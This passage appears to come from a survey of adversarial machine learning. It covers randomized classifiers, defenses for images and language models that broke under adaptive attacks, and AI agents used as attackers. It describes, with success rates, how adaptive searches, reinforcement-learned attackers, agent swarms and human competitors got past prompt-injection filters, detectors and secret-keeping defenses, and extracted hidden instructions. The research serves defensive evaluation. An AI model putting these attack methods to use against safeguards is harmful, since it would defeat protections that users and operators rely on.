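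The proof traces how each side would respond to the other. An attacker penalized for every change alters only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. That changes which label is more common near the boundary, so the defender does better by relabeling the area. Relabeling creates a new boundary, with new inputs for the attacker to push across. The penalty matters because without it the attacker can push every input toward the boundary, and in a simple example with two bell-shaped distributions, the defender then has no better boundary to choose.

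Pinot and colleagues also proved that a mixture can beat any single classifier in this game. Their mixture runs a classifier *h*₁ with probability α and otherwise runs *h*₂, the best classifier against the best attack on *h*₁. If the attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered input, the mixture does strictly better than *h*₁ whenever α is less than 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ. The defender uses *h*₂ with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so an attack that fools only *h*₂ gains less than the penalty. An attack that fools only *h*₁ incurs the same penalty as before but now sometimes fails.

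Meunier and colleagues removed the price and let both sides randomize. Write μ for the defender's probability distribution over classifiers and *Q* for a data distribution that the attacker can produce by moving each input within the limit, possibly at random. They proved that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\operatorname{E}[\ell]\;=\;\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\operatorname{E}[\ell]$$

where inf denotes the lowest value the defender can reach or get arbitrarily close to. In other words, the game has no duality gap. The result extends the minimax theorem to a game with infinitely many pure strategies. It requires a loss that is never negative, has an upper limit and meets a continuity condition. In two-class problems, counting errors satisfies these requirements for neural networks with continuous activation functions. Equilibria that are as close to exact as one likes always exist. An exact one exists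 if, for example, the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers.

An attacker who sees μ but not the draw therefore gains nothing from moving last. The theorem doesn't guarantee the defender a low risk, though. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Meunier and colleagues' mixtures beat a single model by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two models and twelve times as long with four. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method whose idealized version, which updates continuously, provably converges to an equilibrium. The practical version approximates this with discrete steps and a limited number of models.

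### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly what a mixture gains over its members. For an input *x* with label *y*, let *V* be the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some allowed change. Let *M* be the highest probability of drawing a classifier that one particular change fools. If *R* is adversarial risk, then

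$$R(\text{mixture})\;=\;\operatorname{E}_{h}\big[R(h)\big]\;-\;\operatorname{E}_{x,y}\big[V-M\big]$$

The matching penny gap, *V* − *M*, is named after a game in which each player loses by being predictable. In the example on the line, both classifiers are vulnerable at every point, so *V* is always 1. *M* is 1/2 for negative points and 1 for positive points. The average gap is therefore 1/4, which lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4.

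The gap can be as large as 1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of classifiers, each of which the attacker can fool by moving an input in a direction specific to that classifier. Every member has an adversarial risk of 1. A mixture spread evenly over the family has a risk of 0, because any direction the attacker chooses fools only one classifier, and the chance of drawing that one is zero. At the other extreme, if a single change always fools every vulnerable member, the mixture does no better than its best member.

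These comparisons are with the classifiers in the mixture. A designer can also combine them into a new fixed classifier that labels an input positive whenever the mixture's probability of doing so exceeds some threshold. For two-class problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some threshold always gives an adversarial risk at least as low as the mixture's. In the example on the line, any threshold from 1/2 up gives a classifier that labels everything negative. Its adversarial risk is 1/2, better than the mixture's 3/4. But it can't identify positive points, and without an attack, a case the theorem doesn't cover, it makes twice as many errors as the mixture.

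This result doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose model penalizes the attacker for each attack. A penalized attacker may give up on an attack that works only some of the time, a benefit of randomizing that the two-class theorem leaves out. Randomizing is therefore more promising against a spammer with thin margins than against someone who will pay almost anything for one success.

With three or more classes, randomizing can help even if attacking carries no penalty. Suppose three images belong to three different classes, and the attacker can alter any two of them into the same ambiguous image, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to give each ambiguous image one label, so it can protect only one of the originals, and its adversarial risk is 2/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time whatever the attacker does, so its risk is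 1/2. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several data distributions in which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They also identified three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen, so having many classes isn't enough.

A defender who combines classifiers into a fixed one also has to choose the combination carefully. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag show that averaging two classifiers can produce a fixed classifier less robust than either, whereas a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member.

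### Randomness in tests

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10. They trained one model on attacked versions of its training images, a method called adversarial training, and then trained a second model on attacks against the first. A mixture of the two kept 55 percent accuracy under an adaptive attack that used the mixture's exact probabilities, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone.

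Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack was still too weak because it changed the image in whatever direction most increased the average loss of the two models. They proved that, for linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that the defender never runs, and can miss a change that would fool one of the real ones. Their own attack works through the models one at a time and keeps each change that doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. They trained a mixture by Pinot and colleagues' method and measured 61.1 percent robust accuracy with the older type of attack but 40.7 percent with theirs. The first model alone scored 45.7 percent, so the defender would have done best to use only that model. These results remove most of the experimental support for the method, but they don't refute the theorem, which assumes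 a penalty for attacking and a second model that is the exact best reply.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defenses should avoid randomness where possible. They call the benefit an attacker gets from resubmitting the same image the "Nag Factor," after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a defense reuses the same random numbers, it gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help.

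They demonstrated this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the labels. As the attacker made more tries, the randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's at every setting, including the 100 copies per vote that its designers used. The attacker in this test only resubmitted the same image. An attacker who varied the image could learn from a fixed classifier's answers too, as in the two-filter game.

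Lucas and colleagues also ran a standard attack against fixed versions of three randomized defenses. Two were about as robust as the originals, though smoothing needed about five copies per vote. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and cleans it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise, 83 percent when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67 percent with a single pattern. Three patterns were enough to match the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, which seems right, but the 21-point loss with a single pattern is still sizable. The fresh noise may have protected those images, or it may only have interfered with the attack.

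That ambiguity is their other objection to randomness. Many attacks work by following the slope of the model's loss, and noise can hide the slope without removing the damaging inputs. Noise also weakens black-box attacks, which evaluators use to check for hidden weaknesses. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's result, for example, the earlier attack had the correct probabilities and still overstated robustness by about 20 points. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a randomized defense also test a fixed version. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to build one systematically by choosing several sets of random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote over the results. The number of sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

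Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that they measure risk as a long-run error rate, while Lucas and colleagues measure whether any of *N* tries succeeds. The long-run rate matters to a provider that wants less spam overall. Whether any try succeeds matters more if one success could leak a secret or help someone build a weapon.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and learned systems

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a cipher's security should depend on only one secret, the key. The key is easy to replace, and using a good cipher doesn't reveal it. Even a billion billion guesses at a random 128-bit key would have only about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of success.

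The draw in the two-filter game is a one-bit key, which an attacker guesses correctly half of the time. A classifier can use a much longer key, for example to generate its noise, but the extra length may not help, because an attacker needs only an input that works under many of the possible keys, not the exact key that breaking a cipher usually requires. The relevant quantity is *M* from the formula above. If one altered image fools the classifier under 60 percent of all keys, the attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time without learning anything about the key. Lucas and colleagues found that once each vote in a smoothing defense used at least five copies, attackers who knew the fixed noise did essentially no better than attackers who faced fresh noise, so keeping the noise secret added almost nothing to the defense's measured robustness.

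A model's parameters are an even worse secret key, because replacing them usually means retraining the model, and every answer to a query reveals information about them.

### How long a secret lasts

The number of queries an attacker needs to learn a secret depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a filter blocks messages whose spam score exceeds a secret threshold with 1,000 possible values. A spammer who can write messages with chosen scores can find the threshold in ten tests, because each answer rules out half of the remaining values. Guessing a secret code with 1,000 possible values would take about 500 tries on average, because each wrong guess rules out only one value. Classifiers are probably closer to the spam threshold, since they tend to treat similar inputs alike.

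Combining several models doesn't necessarily prevent this. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who learns only whether a classifier accepts or rejects each probe. The classifier takes a majority vote among models that use different features. The attacker reverse engineers the vote by piecing together information about those features, and produces attacks that closely resemble legitimate inputs.

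A leak can end the secrecy all at once. If someone copies a model's parameters or describes its filters to an outsider, attackers no longer need to probe, and the defender may not know about the leak. Attacks built on similar models can also get around a secret without querying the target, as in Goodfellow's example. Secrecy can still have some value. In Pinot and colleagues' game, an attack built to work against an unknown classifier always does strictly worse than the best attack on a known one. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, so a defender has to measure it.

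An attack by Nasr and colleagues on MELON, a defense against prompt injection, succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95 percent of the time with that knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points. MELON's developers could claim that it stopped 24 percent of these attacks while its design stayed private, but only 5 percent after attackers learned how it worked. Stronger attacks might lower both figures.

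The higher figure needs an expiry date, which depends on how quickly attackers can learn the secret. Suppose testers need 5,000 queries to get around a hidden filter, and the provider allows each account 100 queries a day. An attacker with one account would need 50 days, but one with 50 accounts would need a single day. The provider can therefore claim the higher figure for a day at most, unless it can link the accounts or change the secret sooner. Attackers may also need fewer queries than the testers did.

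Replacing the secret on schedule stops attackers from building on what they have learned, but they can still succeed by chance. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of getting through in any week, independently of other weeks, they have a 41 percent chance of getting through at least once in a year. Replacement doesn't help against an input that works under nearly every secret the defender might choose.

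## Published defenses that failed against adaptive attacks

A paper that presents a defense explains how it works and often comes with code and trained parameters, so anyone can study the defense for as long as they like. The published version can't change in response, so whoever tests it afterward moves last. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have attacked published defenses that had looked strong in their designers' own tests. Most of the defenses failed, some losing all their robustness and others only part of it, but a few stayed as robust as their designers had claimed.

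### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The first of these studies, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. At the time, nobody could reliably get neural networks to label adversarial images correctly, so several groups had tried to spot the images and reject them instead. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

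A detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5 percent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, they fooled it every time, and they had to alter the images only about 10 percent more than they would have without it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested defenses accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They covered all nine whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The designers of one defense had dismissed a stronger test as "computationally impossible." They had reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their own best attack, and the re-evaluation reduced it to zero.

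Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the slope of the model's loss with respect to each pixel. A defense masks the gradient if it makes this slope useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. Designers can do this on purpose or by accident, and may do it by adding a processing step that has no slope, random noise, or a computation so long that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. An attack that follows the slope then fails, and the tester records a high robust accuracy. In terms of the adversarial risk formula, masking lowers the measured risk but does not change the true risk.

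Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking, and cautioned that they might not cover every case. One sign is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change an image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure probably means the attack is faulty. Another sign is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who can't. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some masked defenses lack these signs.

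In 2017, designers tested almost no new defenses against adaptive attacks. They tested about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques to attack thirteen of these better-tested defenses from the leading conferences. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of a model without the defense. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. In one case, the supposedly adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defense, which should have warned the designers that their attack was flawed. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing, and all but one, which didn't reply, agreed that the new attacks worked.

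The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. The examples in the first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues, and the rest come from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defense | Designers' result | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
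| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues at first found little wrong with the last defense and expected it to withstand their attack. It was simple, and its designers had built a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack aimed at something slightly different from what an attacker needs, and correcting its aim lowered the defense's measured robustness by 18 points.

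### Why adversarial training held up

Three of the defenses in the table are additions to adversarial training, and all three made it worse. The version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues published, used alone, kept 47 percent accuracy in tests by Athalye and colleagues, who could not get its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

For each batch of training images, adversarial training searches for the allowed changes that do the most damage to the current model, then adjusts the model to label the changed images correctly. Each search runs against the latest version of the model, so by the time the designers commit to a final model, they have already trained it against thousands of the attacker's replies. The defense is only as good as the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net probably weakened their models because they also weakened that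 attack, so the models were never trained on the strongest changes.

The method also leaves the gradient usable, so the designers' tests measured roughly what they were meant to. The designers had run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. They claimed less than their rivals did, since a model with 47 percent accuracy under attack still gets more than half of its images wrong.

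The designers of the other defense whose claim held up, among the nine, had claimed even less robustness. They reported 16 percent accuracy against changes limited to about half the usual size, and the re-evaluation found 15 percent. Plain adversarial training keeps over 70 percent under the same limit. The designers had used a strong attack and published the disappointing result, so their claim was accurate even though the defense was weak.

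Adversarial training still has the standing it had in 2018. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it remains robust in tests but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. For example, a model trained against small changes to every pixel may have little protection against large changes to a few.

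### Twelve defenses for language models

Defenses for image classifiers are easier to test than defenses for language models. With an image classifier, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong, the rules limit how far the attacker can change the image, and a program that needs little compute finds better attacks than any person could. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that none of this holds for language models. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and the attacker can type anything. Gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, so the best attacks have often come from people. A tester may also have to rely on another language model to judge the answers, which inflates the score of a defense that contains a similar judge.

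Testing standards also fell. Many designers went back to testing against static lists of known jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing in image research a decade earlier, and attacked twelve defenses of four kinds.

Three of the twelve change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text that a program has optimized to block harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate programs that screen text for attacks. The remaining two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a model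 from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions, since those probably came from the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defense from four types. They used the first, gradient-based attacks, only against RPO. In the second, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding its better attempts against the defended system. They also gave it the methods section of the defense's paper. In the third, a search program had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose and revise attacks using the target's responses and, against filters, the filter's confidence score. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

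The fourth type of attack came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defense they faced, if any.

The original papers used different tests, so the cleanest comparison is between a static attack and the adaptive search on the same system. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for eight of the defenses using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while an outsider tries to misdirect it. The search counts as successful in a scenario if any of its attempts works. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3, and the other seven defenses protect Gemini 2.5 Pro.

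| System | Static attack | Adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 57% |
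| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent. On the other four defenses' own benchmarks, the attacking model succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80 percent accuracy.

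PIGuard held up best in the table, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many tasks. A company would probably loosen such a filter before using it, and nobody has shown that a loosened version would stop as many attacks.

Some of the "broken" defenses still prevented attacks on a different model, GPT-5 Mini, at 800 queries. Without any defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. With Spotlighting or PIGuard, the search succeeded in just under half. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome these defenses too, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

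The same defense can look nearly perfect when measured by the attack success rate per attempt and useless when measured by the share of challenges that attackers beat. In the human competition, at most 2.4 percent of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, and on one model the rate rounded to zero, but participants still beat every challenge.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors the humans because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two had lower success rates than the program.

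Automated attackers optimize a score, and testers have to watch for cases where the score rises but the attack achieves nothing. One attacking model learned to get a high score by making the target repeat a string it had already repeated many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

A few months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results for eight simpler defenses. The tests covered 100 cases and gave the attacker white-box access to two agents built on small open models. One agent followed injected instructions 56 percent of the time without a defense and 12 percent of the time after training on failed attacks. The other followed them 9 percent of the time without a defense. Adaptive attacks raised every success rate above 50 percent.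 A detector that had flagged 61 percent of the original attacks flagged 1 percent of the new ones on one agent and 10 percent on the other.

Zhan and colleagues note that the adaptive attacks did better against defended agents than the original attacks did against undefended ones. This doesn't show that the defenses were worthless, because the undefended agents never faced the adaptive attacks. The result may also depend on the small size of the models.

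### AI systems as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be tailored to each target. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the tailoring. They gave AI agents the description and code of a defense for image classifiers and asked for images that would defeat it. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations taken from research projects and 24 rewritten as clean exercises for a Google course.

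An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the research versions. Another agent broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the research versions. The two sets used similar ideas, so the research versions were harder mostly because their code was messy. Giving the agents the published paper that had broken a defense didn't help them much. These models date from before the spring of 2025, and models have since become far better at working with unfamiliar code, so the figures mainly show that this work still needed an expert until recently.

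Language models soon took on much of the work of attacking other language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people designed the search and a model wrote the attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML in 2026, lets models run the whole exchange. The attacking model sees how the defender responded and tries something else, for up to 15 rounds, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Across 21 scenarios, success rates were 0 to 1 percent counting only the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent counting all 15.

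Adaptation may not explain all of that increase. An attacker who learned nothing and had a 1 percent chance of success in each round would have a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent rounds. The benchmark shows that a first-round score badly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, but it doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of repeated attempts.

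Jain and colleagues also found that the choice of attacker makes a large difference. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The averages also hid weak points in the defending models. Overall, attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent), but in one scenario they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4. The samples for that scenario are small, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

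Persistence mattered even more in a test that Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them for up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. After 25 rounds, all the defenses that relied on a model had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. By round 277, all five of these defenses that they tested individually had leaked the secrets. The worst leaks came suddenly, after a stretch in which most attempts got nothing and a few extracted fragments, so a tester who stopped early would have seen some leaks but not how serious they would become.

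The one defense that held was a simple program that blocked any response containing text from the hidden instructions. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, half of them with other defenses running alongside it. Deep and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce security in ordinary code, outside the model. The idea is sound, but the test favored the filter, because the scoring program counted a leak only if a secret or a passage of the instructions appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter blocked. A secret in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of testing. Everything else broke, although the remaining defenses, running together without the filter, leaked fragments in only 23 of 5,000 attacks and never leaked a secret.

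The most recent large test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). By the fall of 2026, static prompt injections had stopped working on leading models, and attacks that people had devised for a public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models. The paper tested whether this meant that prompt injection was solved. Its attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and results. In each of 100 scenarios, the group can query the target up to 320 times, and it succeeds if the target takes one specific action that the user never requested. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attack failed.

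| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the full attack in 1 percent of scenarios. Newer Gemini models are better at both resisting attacks and carrying them out. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in about three-quarters of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself, and in a third when the attacker was the stronger model. Developers who test a new model against an older attacker will therefore tend to overestimate its robustness.

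Letting the attacker learn from one scenario to the next had an even larger effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out against Gemini 4 Argon 35 percent of the time over 150 queries when the agents started with no strategies and saved none, but 5 percent of the time when they recorded what had worked and used it in later scenarios. Most benchmarks treat each scenario separately, though real attackers have no reason to discard what they learned in earlier ones.

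These numbers don't estimate how often an attack on a Gemini product would work, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google runs around its models. They also chose harmless target actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing that an action was dangerous. In a smaller test with those defenses on, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 queries per scenario.

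### How researchers choose what to test

The ten detectors, the nine conference defenses, the thirteen after them and the twelve for language models were not random samples, so adding them up does not show that a new defense has perhaps a 5 percent chance of holding up. Some of the choices behind the samples raise the combined survival rate, and others lower it.

The study by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to a census, since it covers every defense of a certain kind from one conference, leaving out two that came with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They reported every defense they had selected, so they didn't hide any failures of their own. Researchers have published dozens of variants of adversarial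 training, the one approach with a good record, but a sample chosen for variety includes few of them. Carlini and colleagues also left most of them out of *AutoAdvExBench* for the sake of variety.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a family of defenses for agents, of which CaMeL is the best known. These agents settle their plan of action before they read any untrusted material, so that material can't add a step. The attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Leaving these defenses out was reasonable, because there would have been little to measure and because such agents can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what they read. But the finding that all twelve defenses failed therefore applies only to defenses that an attack had some chance of beating.

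Publication habits also distort the record of which defenses fail. According to Carlini and colleagues, the field rarely counts breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so people publish breaks in batches and many others probably go unrecorded. These missing breaks make defenses look stronger than they are. Failed attempts to break a defense are presumably even harder to publish, but their absence makes defenses look weaker, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

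Most defenses have never had a serious independent test. In a search of more than 600,000 papers, Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could get only 46 running. By their count, later work had shown just over 30 peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

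The record does support the narrower conclusion that a designer's own report of high robustness is weak evidence unless the defense has some feature that sets it apart from the ones that failed, such as a proof, a fixed plan of action, or training against an attack that is updated as the model changes. Designers had good reason to look for flaws in their own defenses, and by 2020 nearly all of them were trying to, but they kept missing attacks that a small group of outsiders then found with existing tools.

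### What a low attack success rate means

A near-zero success rate on static attacks shows that those attacks don't work on that version of the system. This has some value because many real attackers copy known tricks, and a developer can rerun the same attacks after every update to catch mistakes. A high rate is more informative because it shows that the defense is inadequate. But a low rate can't support a claim about attackers who adapt. No static attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, yet the search beat it in three of four scenarios.

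A successful adaptive attack refutes the claim that the defense is robust under the conditions of the test. It doesn't prove that the idea behind the defense is useless. Tramèr and colleagues say so, and they found that the model inside ME-Net had acquired a little real robustness from its unusual training. A successful attack also doesn't prove that every attacker will make the same effort, so a filter that a determined team beats in 50 queries may still stop people who give up after two.

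How strongly a failed adaptive attack supports a robustness claim depends largely on how capable the attacker is. Three models attacked Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries per scenario and never succeeded. A developer who had used any one of them alone could truthfully have reported that the model withstood 100 percent of adaptive attacks, but with a fourth attacker the figure was 87 percent.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack works on a similar system without the defense, because then the tester knows that the attack isn't simply faulty. Failures by several independent attackers count for more than repeated failures by one. The evidence is also stronger if extra effort has stopped making a difference. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to zero, but they were fairly confident in their final figures because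 doubling the length of the attack and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. The test of Gemini 4 Argon doesn't support similar confidence. The model's resistance fell from 87 percent at 150 queries to 66 percent at 320, when the test ended, so more queries might have lowered it further.

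## Defenses that adjust to each input

Some designers have tried to avoid committing to a fixed model by adjusting part of the defense to each input after it arrives. The attacker has already chosen the altered image by then, so the defender seems to move last.

### Cleaning the input or changing the model

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides these defenses into input purification, which changes the image before passing it to a fixed classifier, and model adaptation, which changes the classifier instead of the image.

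A purifier needs to score how suspicious an image looks without knowing its correct label. SOAP makes two variants of the image and measures how much the classifier's outputs for them differ, assuming that the outputs for an ordinary image will agree. It calculates how each pixel affects the difference, changes the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats this five times. SOAP runs this procedure with 11 limits on the size of the change, and the classifier labels the version with the smallest difference.

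Model adaptation works similarly, except that the program changes something inside the model. One defense, closed-loop control, adds a correction to each layer's output. It searches for the corrections that bring these outputs closest to patterns found in ordinary training images, and the model then labels the image using the corrected outputs.

### Nine defenses re-evaluated

Croce and colleagues tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. The attacker also knew everything about the defense except the random numbers it would draw, including the adjustment procedure and the parameters of any helper models. The table compares the robust accuracy each designer reported with the accuracy found in the re-evaluation and the accuracy of the static model, which is the same classifier without the adjustment. Running time is relative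 to the static model.

| Defense | Running time | Designers' result | Re-evaluation | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Natural supervision | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| ADP | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0% |
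| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| SOAP | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0% |

The closed-loop control figures are for changes a quarter of the usual size. Its designers had not documented all their settings, and the copy that Croce and colleagues built scored only 34.5 percent even under the type of attack the designers had used.

Adjustment improved none of the five static models that were already robust, and it made the first four in the table worse. Three of those four models lost two points or less on about 1,000 images, and Hedge Defense left two other static models almost unchanged, so the results are stronger evidence that adjustment didn't help than that it usually does harm. Croce and colleagues also had to test natural supervision on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it.

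ADP made the largest real gain, raising accuracy under attack from 0 to 33.7 percent. It adds random noise to an image, removes it with a separate model, and averages the classifier's outputs over ten such runs. But adversarial training alone keeps 47 percent accuracy under the same limit without adding to the running time. Defenses that adjust to each input are also too slow for many uses. If a classifier takes a hundredth of a second to label an image, SOAP takes about five seconds.

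Most of the designers had used static attacks, which alter images to fool the static model and then try those images on the full defense. Some also misused AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that returns the original image whenever it fails. Many of the attacks fail against a robust static model, so many of the images used to test the defenses were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9 percent on images produced this way and 52.2 percent when Croce and colleagues kept the altered images from failed attacks.

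Anti-adversaries shows how an adjustment can raise a robustness score without making the model more robust. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, but the extra confidence masks the gradient. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, the model scored 66.6 percent with or without the defense.

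### Why a known response is a first move

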